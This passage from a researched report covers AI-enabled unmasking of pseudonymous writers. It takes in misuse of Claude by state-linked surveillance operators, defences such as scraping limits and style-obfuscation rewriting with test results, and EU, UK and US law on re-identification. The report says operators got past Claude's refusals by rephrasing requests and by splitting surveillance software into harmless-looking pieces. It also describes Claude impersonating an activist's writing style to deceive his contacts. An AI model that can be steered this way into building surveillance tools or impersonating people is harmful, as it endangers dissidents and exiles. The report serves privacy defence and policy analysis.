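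HIATUS was due to run for 45 months and so should have ended around the middle of 2026, but papers crediting its funding were still appearing in October. IARPA funds research and leaves operations to other agencies, which do not normally disclose their methods. The public record therefore shows what the United States paid researchers to build, but not whether anyone has used it to find a particular author.

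### What state-linked operators did with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence of actual use. It describes surveillance operations that the company found on its own service between January and July. The table shows four that the company links to governments.

| Operation | What the operators did | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|
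| Recruiting informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria, probably for Chinese state security | Matched identities across platforms and profiled people with money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang | Messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels |
| Chinese police and local state security | Named 10 private citizens for "control" and profiled activists abroad | Social media, news and a government database |
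| Two Iranian units | Built tools to unmask messenger users and tie phone numbers to people, and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Phone numbers, data from a malicious browser extension, and 155,216 tweets |
| A consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Built a system to compile a dossier on any phone number | Calls, texts and recorded voices from about 25 million SIM cards |

Anthropic has high confidence in the Iranian link but low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security.

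Two of the Chinese operators' tasks resemble the research in earlier sections. Matching identities across platforms is account linking, and picking out people with money troubles from their messages is author profiling. A commercial surveillance vendor came even closer to that research when it gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic found this operation at a pilot stage and saw no sign that the later steps had reached real targets.

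Anthropic does not describe anyone comparing writing styles in any of these cases. The operators used phone numbers, stolen identities, group memberships and what people had written about themselves. The closest thing to stylometry was the system in Mali, which could recognise speakers by voice when they changed SIM cards.

One influence operation, which Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group rather than a state, copied a real activist's writing style. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then used it to hold political conversations in his style with his contacts, who apparently did not know. As in the imitation experiments by Iyyer's team, a large body of public writing let someone pose as its author.

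A government that can demand call records and match them to a national register does not need to identify people by their writing style. Stylometry would help it most against people whose records it cannot demand, such as an exile who posts under a pseudonym from a foreign phone. A company would also find these cases hardest to detect, because anyone can download LUAR and run it without using Anthropic's servers. The Malian system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further development but left the finished system working. Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence that states profile dissidents with AI, but they do little to show that states don't use stylometry.

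Claude's refusals gave uneven protection. It refused one request for a report on people to suppress, but the operator rephrased the request and got a usable report. It also refused explicit requests from the Iranian units to profile people, but helped write much of their surveillance software, since a program that looks up phone numbers can seem harmless on its own.

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) examined the same cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. They are researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, they argue that AI has removed part of the need for translators, analysts and engineers, which used to limit how many exiles a state could watch. They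 also note that Anthropic's evidence does not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. The commentary takes all its cases from Anthropic, so it interprets them but does not independently confirm them.

Their main technical proposal is that AI companies stop relying on words associated with repression and instead look for combinations of tasks, such as monitoring social media, locating people, finding their weaknesses and inferring their politics. This would probably have caught several of the operations above. It would be less useful against authorship verification, because that can consist of a single question about whether two texts share an author, which a teacher, a Wikipedia volunteer and a secret policeman would all phrase in much the same way.

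Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn the communities under surveillance, as Google and Apple already warn individual users targeted by state hackers. This would be harder for an AI company, because an exile whose posts someone pasted into its chatbot may never have used it.

### Restricting access to the text

All these searches begin with a large collection of other people's writing, so a site can make them harder by limiting how much anyone can copy. Lermen and colleagues consider this the most useful short-term defence, and recommend limiting how fast a program can request user data, detecting automated copying (scraping), and restricting bulk downloads.

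Wikipedia can do little of this without abandoning its principles, since it exists to let people copy it. Reddit is a business and has gone much further. In 2023 it began charging heavy users of its API, through which other software requests its data, and cut off Pushshift, the archive Khan and colleagues had used to build the Million User Dataset. It later restored Pushshift's access, but only for use by moderators.

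Reddit's price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests was high enough to close popular phone apps, which make billions of requests, but it was much less of an obstacle to someone unmasking users. One request could return up to 100 comments, so collecting the latest 1,000 comments from each of 100,000 accounts would take a million requests and cost $240. At the free limit of 100 requests a minute, it would take about a week. Reddit could prohibit such a project in its terms and cancel the account that ran it, but these measures work only if Reddit notices.

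Researchers lost more than moderators when Reddit cut off Pushshift. Moderators, who had used it to look up a newcomer's deleted posts, regained access weeks later. Researchers had been able to study years of discussion without asking permission, and anyone who wants to repeat or check a published experiment now needs approval that the original team did not.

Since 2025 Reddit has also let users hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile pages. This stops a former partner or an angry stranger from reading everything an account has written in one place. When someone posts in a forum, its moderators can still see that person's full history for 28 days. Other members can't, so they find it harder to tell whether a persuasive poster is a spammer or a fraud.

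When a user hides their profile, their comments still appear in the forums under their username. A program that copies whole forums can sort the comments by username and rebuild the user's history, so large-scale matching remains possible. Hiding a profile mainly protects against a casual search by hand.

Reddit also licenses its users' comments to Google and OpenAI, so blocking scrapers does not keep those comments out of training data. Iyyer's team thinks models learn to recognise an account from that data.

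Restrictions don't affect copies people already have. Pushshift's older files still circulate, and so do LUAR's weights. Suppose the nurse's two forums had been on Reddit. An archive that stopped in 2023 would hold years of lugger52's posts but none of greyheron's, because she opened that account later. New limits could still make greyheron's posts harder to collect, and a searcher needs text from both accounts to link them.

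## Rewriting a text to hide its author

If the nurse suspected that someone was comparing accounts, she could change how she writes as greyheron. Researchers use the term authorship obfuscation for rewriting a text so that its author is harder to recognise. A writer can do it by hand or with software.

### Disguise by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether people with no training could disguise their writing. They recruited 45 writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and paid each up to $5 for about an hour's work. Each writer supplied about 6,500 words of old essays or work reports, which the researchers used to train three classifiers. The writers then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In one they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the other they described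 their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading a 2,500-word sample.

The classifiers attributed ordinary samples correctly more than 95% of the time. On the disguised pieces their accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, and only the best classifier, which measured 557 features, did any better. The classifiers attributed the imitations to McCarthy up to 67% of the time. Machine translation did not hide the author, though the researchers had expected it to. Translating passages into German, Japanese or both and back into English with Google's and Microsoft's translators lowered accuracy only a little and often changed the meaning.

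The experiment made disguise look more effective than it was, because it measured accuracy before disguise on other parts of the same essays and reports, and accuracy after disguise on new pieces on a set subject. A change of subject lowers accuracy even when the writer isn't hiding. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) added a control group who described their neighbourhoods normally, and concluded that the original study had overstated the effect. Disguise and imitation still lowered the classifiers' accuracy to about 20% with ten candidates, compared with 10% for guessing. Round-trip translation also helped, though less than disguise by hand, perhaps because translation software had improved since 2012.

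A disguise is much easier to keep up for 500 words than for eighteen months of forum posts. Each lapse would give a searcher a sample of the nurse's normal style. A disguise without lapses would become a recognizable style itself and link all the disguised posts. One Hacker News user tried writing in a deliberately artificial style, and costco's site still found the account.

Machine imitation seems less reliable than the 2012 result suggests. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) states its main finding in its title. A forger who simply asks a language model to copy someone's style should not expect to fool a verifier.

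### What rewriting software trades away

The first rewriting programs followed rules, such as swapping in synonyms or expanding "don't" to "do not". *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) describes these programs as fast but their output as often ungrammatical. Later programs looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give the wrong answer, and the resulting text was often hard to read.

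Dilworth judges such programs on three qualities: safety (the author is hard to trace), soundness (the meaning survives) and sensibility (the text still reads well). In his tests on a single essay, these qualities conflicted. Translation and line-by-line paraphrase made the essay harder to trace but also harder to read, and the paraphrasing program replaced some sentences with a repeated phone number. The best method against stylometry software was to insert invisible characters and swap in look-alike letters from other alphabets, which human readers would hardly notice. But Dilworth concedes that ordinary text cleaning would remove them, so this method protects a writer only from searchers who don't clean the text first.

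Newer systems use language models, which write one word at a time by choosing among likely next words. JAMDEC, from 2024, restricts that choice, a technique called constrained decoding. It extracts keywords from the original, uses a small model to write many new versions around them, and filters out the poor ones. KiP, also from 2024, trains a model with reinforcement learning, scoring its rewrites higher when they hide the author, keep the meaning and read fluently.

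Ma and colleagues compared the two on Reddit posts by 250 people. After rewriting, they used LUAR to try to match one post by each person to another. Other software scored each rewrite on how well it kept the meaning and how grammatical it was.

| Single posts | Right person in LUAR's top eight | Meaning kept (out of 100) | Grammar (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46% | – | – |
| KiP | 18% | 65 | 63 |
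| JAMDEC | 8% | 20 | 91 |

Guessing would succeed 3% of the time. JAMDEC hid people better, but it often lost the point of the post and repeated itself. KiP kept more of the meaning but stayed close to the original wording and sometimes broke words into fragments. Someone asking strangers for help with debt needs a post that is grammatical and keeps its meaning, so neither system would serve them well.

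### Paraphrasing against current models

Most people would ask a chatbot to reword their text. Iyyer's team tested this defence by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author harder to recognise while keeping the content. They made two versions of each text, asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author, and averaged the results.

| Texts | Model guessing | Author named, original | Author named, paraphrased |
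|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| New stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| New research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing prevented more than 60% of the identifications of private reviewers but only about a tenth of those of paper authors. This may be because a paper's subject alone often points to its authors, and paraphrasing doesn't change the subject. The reviews all came from one field, so style may have mattered more in identifying the reviewers, but that result is based on the writing of only six people.

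Paraphrasing did little to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It named the writer for 32 of these stories from the original text and for 27.5, on average, from the paraphrases. A novelist with a large readership who publishes under a second name therefore can't rely on paraphrasing.

The team reported no paraphrasing test with Fable 5.2, their strongest model, so the table's figures may understate the current risk.

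Paraphrasing can also draw attention to the text. In a separate test on texts where a model had written or polished a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose as machine-written 81% of the time. Members of a forum for people trying to stop drinking might take a post that reads like a chatbot's for spam, or suspect that its author has something to hide.

### Many posts from one account

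Another weakness of rewriting each post separately is that a searcher can average many posts to bring out any faint trace of the author that every rewritten post keeps. Averaging reduces the random variation between posts but leaves the trace. If the variation is independent from post to post, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of posts, so the trace is four times as clear with 16 posts as with one, and about seven times as clear with 50.

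Ma and colleagues designed a system called AAST to protect whole accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A summarising model produces vaguer versions of each post, and the program picks one that keeps the meaning and the mood.
2. A language model writes four new posts from the vaguer version.
3. The program discards the two that are closest in style to the original.
4. It chooses between the remaining two by checking how each would affect the account's whole group of posts.

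In the test, each person had two groups of rewritten posts, and a searcher tried to match them. The last step gives each candidate post a score, and lower is better:

Score = 0.6 × (similarity to the same person's other group) − 0.4 × (average similarity to the eight most similar groups by other people)

Suppose one candidate post would give the nurse's group a similarity of 0.70 to her other group and 0.60 to her nearest neighbours. Its score is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18. A second candidate, with similarities of 0.60 and 0.65, scores 0.36 − 0.26 = 0.10, so the program would normally choose it. The formula favours posts that make her group less similar to her other group and more similar to other people's. When scores are almost tied, the program picks the post that shares fewer character sequences with her other group.

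The table shows how often LUAR put the right person in its top eight.

| Posts in each group | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| KiP | 18% | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| JAMDEC | 8% | 27% | 42% | 75% |
| AAST, using the model Phi-4 | 4% | 12% | 32% | 61% |

With one post to work from, LUAR identified authors only slightly better than chance after AAST had rewritten the text. With 16 posts, it found the right person most of the time, even though AAST had taken the whole group into account when rewriting every post. The test stopped at 16 posts, and many forum members have written hundreds. RUPTA, a 2025 system that simply has a language model rewrite each text, was much worse than AAST at hiding authors in large groups, and its rewrites were often nearly as easy to match as unaltered posts.

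AAST had an advantage in this test because it was tested against LUAR, the same searcher it had used to choose its posts. Ma and colleagues therefore added a searcher that counts sequences of characters and words, which AAST had not used in this form to choose its posts. With 16 posts, this searcher put the right person in its top eight 22% of the time, compared with 79% for unaltered posts. AAST therefore also protected against a different method, although LUAR was still better at finding the right person.

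AAST's rewritten posts scored about 95 for grammar, but single posts scored only 55 for meaning. About one Reddit post in six changed mood, from positive to negative or the reverse. Ma and colleagues also warn that making one person's posts resemble other people's may lead a searcher to accuse someone else. In a small forum, rewriting the nurse's posts could lead to another member being accused.

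AAST also suits a researcher releasing a dataset, who can rewrite everything before anyone sees it, better than it suits the nurse. She posts one message at a time, and nine years of lugger52's posts are already public in her normal style. The test closest to her situation used journalists' tweets and articles, and software had rewritten only one of the two. With the better version of AAST, the searcher's top eight candidates included the right journalist 5% to 8% of the time, but without a figure for unaltered text it is hard to tell how much of this protection came from the rewriting.

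### Advice from the software that does the matching

A writer can also run a matching system on a draft and change the features that identify them. Zhang and Zhang built such a system for news authors. It compares a draft with articles by known writers, measuring features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of words, and uses GPT-4.1 to judge the similarity. It then suggests changes to the features that contributed most to a match. The writer can make these changes by hand or give them to a model as instructions for a rewrite.

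Researchers tested a system's rewriting advice against two kinds of searcher. One suspected a particular author and had up to 500 of that author's articles. Half the test texts were by the suspect, and the score combined precision and recall, with 1 as the best result and about 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.83 on unaltered articles, 0.76 after plain paraphrasing and 0.56 after rewriting with the system's advice. The other searcher had no suspect and used a database of many authors. This searcher's top three candidates included the right author for 15.6% of unaltered articles, 3.5% of paraphrased articles and 1.2% of articles rewritten with the advice.

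Plain paraphrasing therefore protected writers reasonably well from a searcher with no suspect, but poorly from one who had a name in mind and a lot of that person's writing. Guided rewriting did much better against the second kind of searcher, but the advice came from the same system that then tried to identify the author. A searcher who measured other features might still find a match, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

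The system also sends the draft to OpenAI, which is a risk for someone who would be in danger if anyone saw it early. Dilworth ran his rewriting programs on his own computer for this reason. The 2022 replication points out that a whistleblower may have no safe computer to use, and recommends further research on disguising writing by hand, partly because that requires no computer.

### What rewriting leaves in place

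All these systems try to keep the meaning, which includes content signals. JAMDEC builds its new sentences around keywords, and in a post by greyheron those might be "harbour", "night shift" and "collie". The rewritten post would sound like someone else but still describe the same woman. The change would hardly affect Lermen and colleagues' method, which matches facts.

Models' explanations for their guesses also suggest that content matters. Iyyer's team sorted Fable 5.2's explanations for its guesses about who wrote conference reviews and found that those for correct guesses more often cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work. Explanations that focused on a review's layout more often accompanied wrong names. The content of Vitalik Buterin's translated document similarly revealed him as its author.

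AAST's first step partly solves this by replacing specific statements with vaguer ones. The nurse could do the same by hand, writing "I work odd hours" instead of "I'm on nights above the harbour". Readers on the drinking forum would lose little. But some posts depend on their details. An employee who reports unsafe equipment has to say which equipment, and that may narrow the possible authors to three people.

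A writer also cannot take back what a model has already learned. Developers train a model on a copy of the web and then fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the nurse deleted lugger52's posts tomorrow, existing models would still recognise that account's style as well as they do today. Deletion could keep the posts out of later models only if no archive used for training had kept a copy. It would, however, stop a searcher from reading the posts on the site.

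### Precautions that address the evidence

The nurse's best precaution depends on who is looking for her. If she is hiding from a stranger on the drinking forum, she should leave out details that could lead to a staff page or a local news story. To hide from a former partner, she would also need to disguise her phrasing. If a language model that may have learned lugger52's style is used to find her, she would have to change her phrasing and avoid anything lugger52 is known for.

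She already keeps her subjects apart, which helps against software that relies on vocabulary and against searchers who look at which forums an account uses. It helps much less against a searcher who combines facts, because a single mention of the dog on each forum connects the two accounts.

The most useful habit is probably never to repeat a detail across accounts. Lermen and colleagues' film test showed how quickly accounts become easier to link as they share more details. Following this habit in future posts is free and needs no software. But after nine years, the woman who posts as lugger52 will find it hard to remember everything she has disclosed under that name. A sensible start would be to search her old posts for the town, the dog and the job before she writes as greyheron.

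Posting less also helps, but in a small pool even a few posts can identify the writer. Among Ma and colleagues' 250 people, LUAR found the right person 98% of the time from four unaltered posts in each group. In a pool of 100,000, a searcher would need far more text, so a few dozen posts might still be fairly safe. Closing an account and starting another keeps each history short, but this helps only if the writer changes more than the username. antirez's tool still found the old accounts of a Hacker News user who switched every year or two.

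A person who keeps changing accounts and never mentions a job, a town or a dog gives up much of what makes a forum worth joining. The other members of the drinking forum know greyheron, and some of them may be helping her because she told them about the night shifts.

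## What the law says about linking and unmasking

Suppose the nurse's two forums are on Reddit. A university researcher studying ban evasion downloads the posts of 100,000 accounts, runs them through LUAR and finds that lugger52 and greyheron probably belong to one person. He then finds her name using a boat's registration number in an old lugger52 photograph. European Union law regulates everything he has done. Britain adds a criminal offence that probably doesn't apply to him. American law mostly controls when a court may force a website to reveal a user, and he identified her without Reddit's help.

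### Personal data without a name

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information. The law applies to a researcher working in the EU wherever the account's owner lives.

A person can be identifiable before anyone knows her legal name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The draft counts someone as identifiable if others can distinguish them from other people in a way that allows them to be treated differently. A forum member can mock greyheron or get her banned without knowing who she is. On that reading, the researcher was handling personal data when he linked the accounts, before he looked at the photograph.

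In law, "pseudonymisation" is a safeguard in which an organisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately, as a hospital might before sharing patient records. The term does not cover the usernames the nurse chose for herself. Reddit holds her email and network addresses, so her posts are personal data in its hands. For anyone else, her posts are personal data if they could identify her by means "reasonably likely to be used". The GDPR's preamble lists cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing as factors to consider.

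Information can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The holder of a published text has to consider whether capable readers could identify the person. The EDPB cites a case about a press release that described a person without naming them. Because press releases are meant for journalists, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, asked whether an investigative journalist could identify the person. Journalists can also read greyheron's posts, as can her former partner.

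### EDPS v SRB

The leading case on coded data began with a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

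The Court of Justice ruled on three points. One was that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who express them, so a regulator can show that a comment relates to its writer without analysing the comment's purpose and effect. By that reasoning, the nurse's opinions about hull paint relate to her as much as her posts about drinking do.

The Court of Justice also rejected the supervisor's argument that coded data are always personal data for everybody. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if the firm could not undo the coding or attribute the comments by other means, such as cross-checking. According to the Court's summary, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

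The Court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collector's position when it collects the data. The agency knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell the writers about Deloitte even if Deloitte could never identify them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the Court's reasoning to the GDPR.

### What cheap matching does to the test

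The comments sent to Deloitte were unsigned written remarks about a bank. When the agency collected them, few people would have thought it worthwhile to compare them with everything the commenters might have posted elsewhere. By February 2026, Lermen and colleagues could investigate a Hacker News user for $1 to $4.

Under the legal test, data can count as anonymous when identifying people would take too much time or money, which gives practical obscurity some legal force. If identification becomes easier, an unchanged file can become personal data. The EDPB does not expect organisations to redo assessments they made under its predecessor's 2014 guidance, but it recommends periodic checks. An organisation that released forum posts as anonymous a few years ago has good reason to check now whether they still qualify.

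Besides price, the EDPB considers whether a technique's answers are precise and reliable enough to distinguish someone and treat them differently. The verifier in the first section, which flagged 100 wrong accounts for every right one, would hardly meet that standard by itself. How much people disclose also matters, as Lermen's film test showed. One archive can therefore contain some authors who are identifiable and others who are nearly anonymous. Its holder can't easily tell which are which, so the safe course is to treat the whole archive as personal data.

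The draft guidelines offer three criteria for checking whether a dataset is anonymous. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer things about them from it. An archive that replaced Reddit usernames with numbers but kept each person's posts together would probably fail all three. The holder can still show that nobody can be identified despite the failure. But the EDPB warns that detailed records with many attributes are the easiest to re-identify, and nine years of forum posts is a very detailed record.

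Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a contractual ban on identifying people carries less weight than a legal one. Ma and colleagues plan to share posts about poverty only with researchers who accept a contractual ban, which reduces the risk but would not by itself make the posts anonymous. I think the guidelines give even legal bans too much weight, since a man who means to harass the nurse is already prepared to break the law.

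The guidelines are not final. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October.

### Is a style profile biometric data?

The GDPR bans processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. It defines biometric data as data that come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and allow or confirm their unique identification. LUAR's 512 numbers come from technical processing, and the researcher computed them to find a person. It is unclear whether writing habits are behavioural characteristics in this sense and whether they identify people uniquely.

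Krausová's *Online Behavior Recognition* (2018) is about how people browse and use their devices, but its argument supports counting writing habits as biometric data. She points out that the law is meant to be neutral between technologies and that no biometric system is fully reliable, so a high error rate should not exempt a system from the rules. In her view, data become biometric once they let a system recognise one person among everybody enrolled in it. She also cites a technical classification that lists authorship as one of five kinds of behavioural biometrics. The nurse's habit of never using a semicolon is certainly behaviour, and a searcher can use it because the nurse doesn't notice it.

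*Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection* (2026) makes the opposing case that digital behavioural data do not, as a rule, identify a person stably and unequivocally. On this view, they remain personal data, but the ban does not apply. The standard examples also support a narrow reading. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* lists voice, gait and the movements of signing a name, which all come directly from the body. Writing style is less stable than any of these, since software trained on someone's blog often fails to recognise their tweets.

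The dispute is about how reliable "unique identification" has to be. An earlier EU advisory body, whose opinion Krausová quotes, thought the answer depended partly on the size of the database. If so, a LUAR profile might be biometric in Ma's pool of 250 people but not in a search of all Reddit. This would make the rule awkward to follow, but it matches how the GDPR treats identifiability. The narrower reading is easier to apply and fits the examples better, though it will become harder to defend as the software improves.

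Even the broad reading would not cover the method most likely to reveal the nurse's name. Lermen and colleagues' software compares facts such as a job, a harbour and a dog, none of which is a behavioural characteristic. The researcher would therefore face only the ordinary rules when comparing such facts, even though the strictest rules would apply to comparing punctuation.

greyheron has some protection either way, because posts about a drinking problem are health data, which the GDPR covers with the same ban. An exception allows the use of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The nurse published her posts as greyheron, but she has not made it public that a named nurse at a named hospital is trying to stop drinking. The biometric question therefore matters most for lugger52, whose posts about boats contain nothing sensitive.

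Other laws define biometric data differently. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets people sue companies for misusing fingerprints or face scans, excludes "writing samples" and information derived from them, so it doesn't cover a LUAR profile. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data without requiring that it allow unique identification. *Hot Take*, a post on Blueskeye's company blog, argues that even a transcript of speech therefore qualifies. The wording supports this, but a regulator would probably hesitate to call every transcript biometric.

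The closest enforcement precedent is the case against Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the web, turned the faces into lists of numbers and sold searches of them. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million. Clearview said the regulator had no authority over it because it has no business in the EU. The case shows that European regulators do not accept public availability as permission to build a search tool. But it would not settle whether writing style is biometric, because nobody doubts that a face is.

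### What researchers may do

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research. Researchers may reuse data that others collected for a different purpose. They need not notify 100,000 people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, and they may refuse to erase someone's data if doing so would seriously impair the study. They still need a legal basis for using the data, such as a public university's task in the public interest, and approval from an ethics board does not replace it.

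He must also protect the people he studies, and he must not identify anyone if he can answer his question without doing so. He probably breaks this second rule by looking up the boat's registration, because he only needs to know whether two accounts share an owner to measure how well LUAR links them. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB's guidelines for scientists also recommend secure computing environments, confidentiality agreements and pseudonymised data.

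It is less clear who counts as a researcher. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions. A definition would matter for projects like the Hacker News tool that antirez, a programmer, built at home and described on his blog. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed adding a definition to the GDPR. The member states support one based on general principles, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

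Each country sets its own exemptions for journalism. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity. In 2003 the Court of Justice held, under the law the GDPR replaced, that publishing on an open web page is not purely personal. A man who posts greyheron's name would therefore have to comply with the GDPR. Her former partner, searching at home and telling no one, can argue that the law does not apply to him, while the researcher, who probably means her no harm, has far more rules to follow.

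### Names held in model weights

An AI model can hold personal data without storing a recognisable record of anyone. Under a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting that data from it and of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

Iyyer's team found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writers of many conference reviews that had never been public. It could do this only because training had connected those people's names with how and what they write. This is strong evidence that the model holds personal data about them, though the team did not set out to test that. The model identified none of the reviewers it rated as unknown, so whether it holds personal data may differ from person to person, as with the archive of posts.

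LUAR is a harder case. A searcher who enters greyheron's posts gets back 512 numbers and no name. The searcher supplies all the personal data, so LUAR's weights might pass the EDPB's test even though people can use them to unmask others. The GDPR regulates what people do with personal data, so a tool that contains none is largely outside it until someone runs it on a real person's posts.

The nurse can ask Reddit to delete her posts and ask an AI developer to leave them out of its next training run, but neither step changes a model that already exists. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model, but the order must be proportionate. A regulator is unlikely to protect one forum member by ordering the erasure of a model that millions of people use. A developer could more easily block answers that name her,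 but the model would keep whatever it had learned, and the block would not work on models that people run on their own computers.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the text quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This rule resembles the Court of Justice's ruling on Deloitte, but the proposal adds that information would not become personal merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone.

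This addition matters for anyone who publishes text. Suppose a university releases forum posts with the usernames removed. It cannot identify who wrote them, but people who download them and run LUAR may be able to. Under the Court's existing case law, data that an organisation passes to people with the means to identify someone are personal data for the organisation too. Under the Commission's wording, the university could argue that the posts were not personal data in its hands.

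The member states rejected the proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. A draft from February 2026 had already dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The position they agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymised data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

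The new rules may still include part of the change. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, described a September draft under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. An earlier Council of the EU working paper proposed moving the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the preamble into the binding text. It also proposed that the EDPB specify when pseudonymisation is effective.

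Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. He expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only then. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb compares how members of the Parliament want to change the package and counts more than 1,000 amendments. The existing definition applies until the two sides agree.

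### Britain's re-identification offence

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. Section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* also makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify "de-identified personal data" without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Data are de-identified if someone has processed them so that they "can no longer be attributed, without more, to a specific data subject".

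This offence probably does not cover the researcher, even if he works in Britain. The words "no longer" suggest data that once identified the person. greyheron's posts never carried the nurse's name, and no organisation removed it. A prosecutor could reply that Reddit knows her email address and shows the public only a username, which amounts to de-identifying her. But Reddit is displaying the name she chose, and courts usually read criminal offences narrowly when the wording is unclear.

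The offence would fit better if a university had collected greyheron's posts, replaced her username with a code and shared the file. Someone who used stylometry to trace the file back to her would have undone a deliberate safeguard. Tracing it only to her username might also count, because British law lists online identifiers among the things that can identify a person.

An accused person can avoid conviction by proving one of several defences:

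- The re-identification was necessary to prevent, investigate or detect crime, or a law or court authorised it.
- It was justified in the public interest in the particular circumstances.
- The accused reasonably believed that they had the consent of the person concerned, or would have had it if the person had known.
- They acted with a view to publishing journalistic, academic, artistic or literary material, and reasonably believed that the re-identification was in the public interest.
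- They were testing how well the data had been de-identified.

Section 172, *Re-identification: effectiveness testing conditions*, sets the terms of the last defence. The tester must not intend to cause damage or distress, must reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, and must notify the regulator or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible. If the researcher had worked from the university's coded file, he could have relied on this defence by reporting that stylometry defeated the coding, but he would still have had to justify looking up the nurse's name.

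The offence depends on whether whoever de-identified the data consented. The nurse's own consent matters only as a defence. Parliament protected the safeguards that organisations apply to data, so the offence does little for people who rely on a username they chose themselves.

### American courts and the anonymous speaker

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the researcher could usually link public posts there without needing a legal basis. The country's strongest protection for anonymous writers comes from the First Amendment, which limits what the government can do.

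In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 under a law that required campaign literature to name its author. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck the law down and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The decision limits the government's power to make speakers identify themselves, but it does not stop private individuals from recognising an author by her writing.

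Most disputes about online pseudonyms start with a lawsuit. Someone who believes a pseudonymous post has defamed them sues "John Doe" and asks the court to make the website reveal who he is. In 2001 a New Jersey appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do first in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, a case about posts on a Yahoo message board:

1. Try to notify the anonymous writer, for example by posting on the same board, and allow time to respond.
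2. Identify the exact statements at issue.
3. State a valid legal claim.
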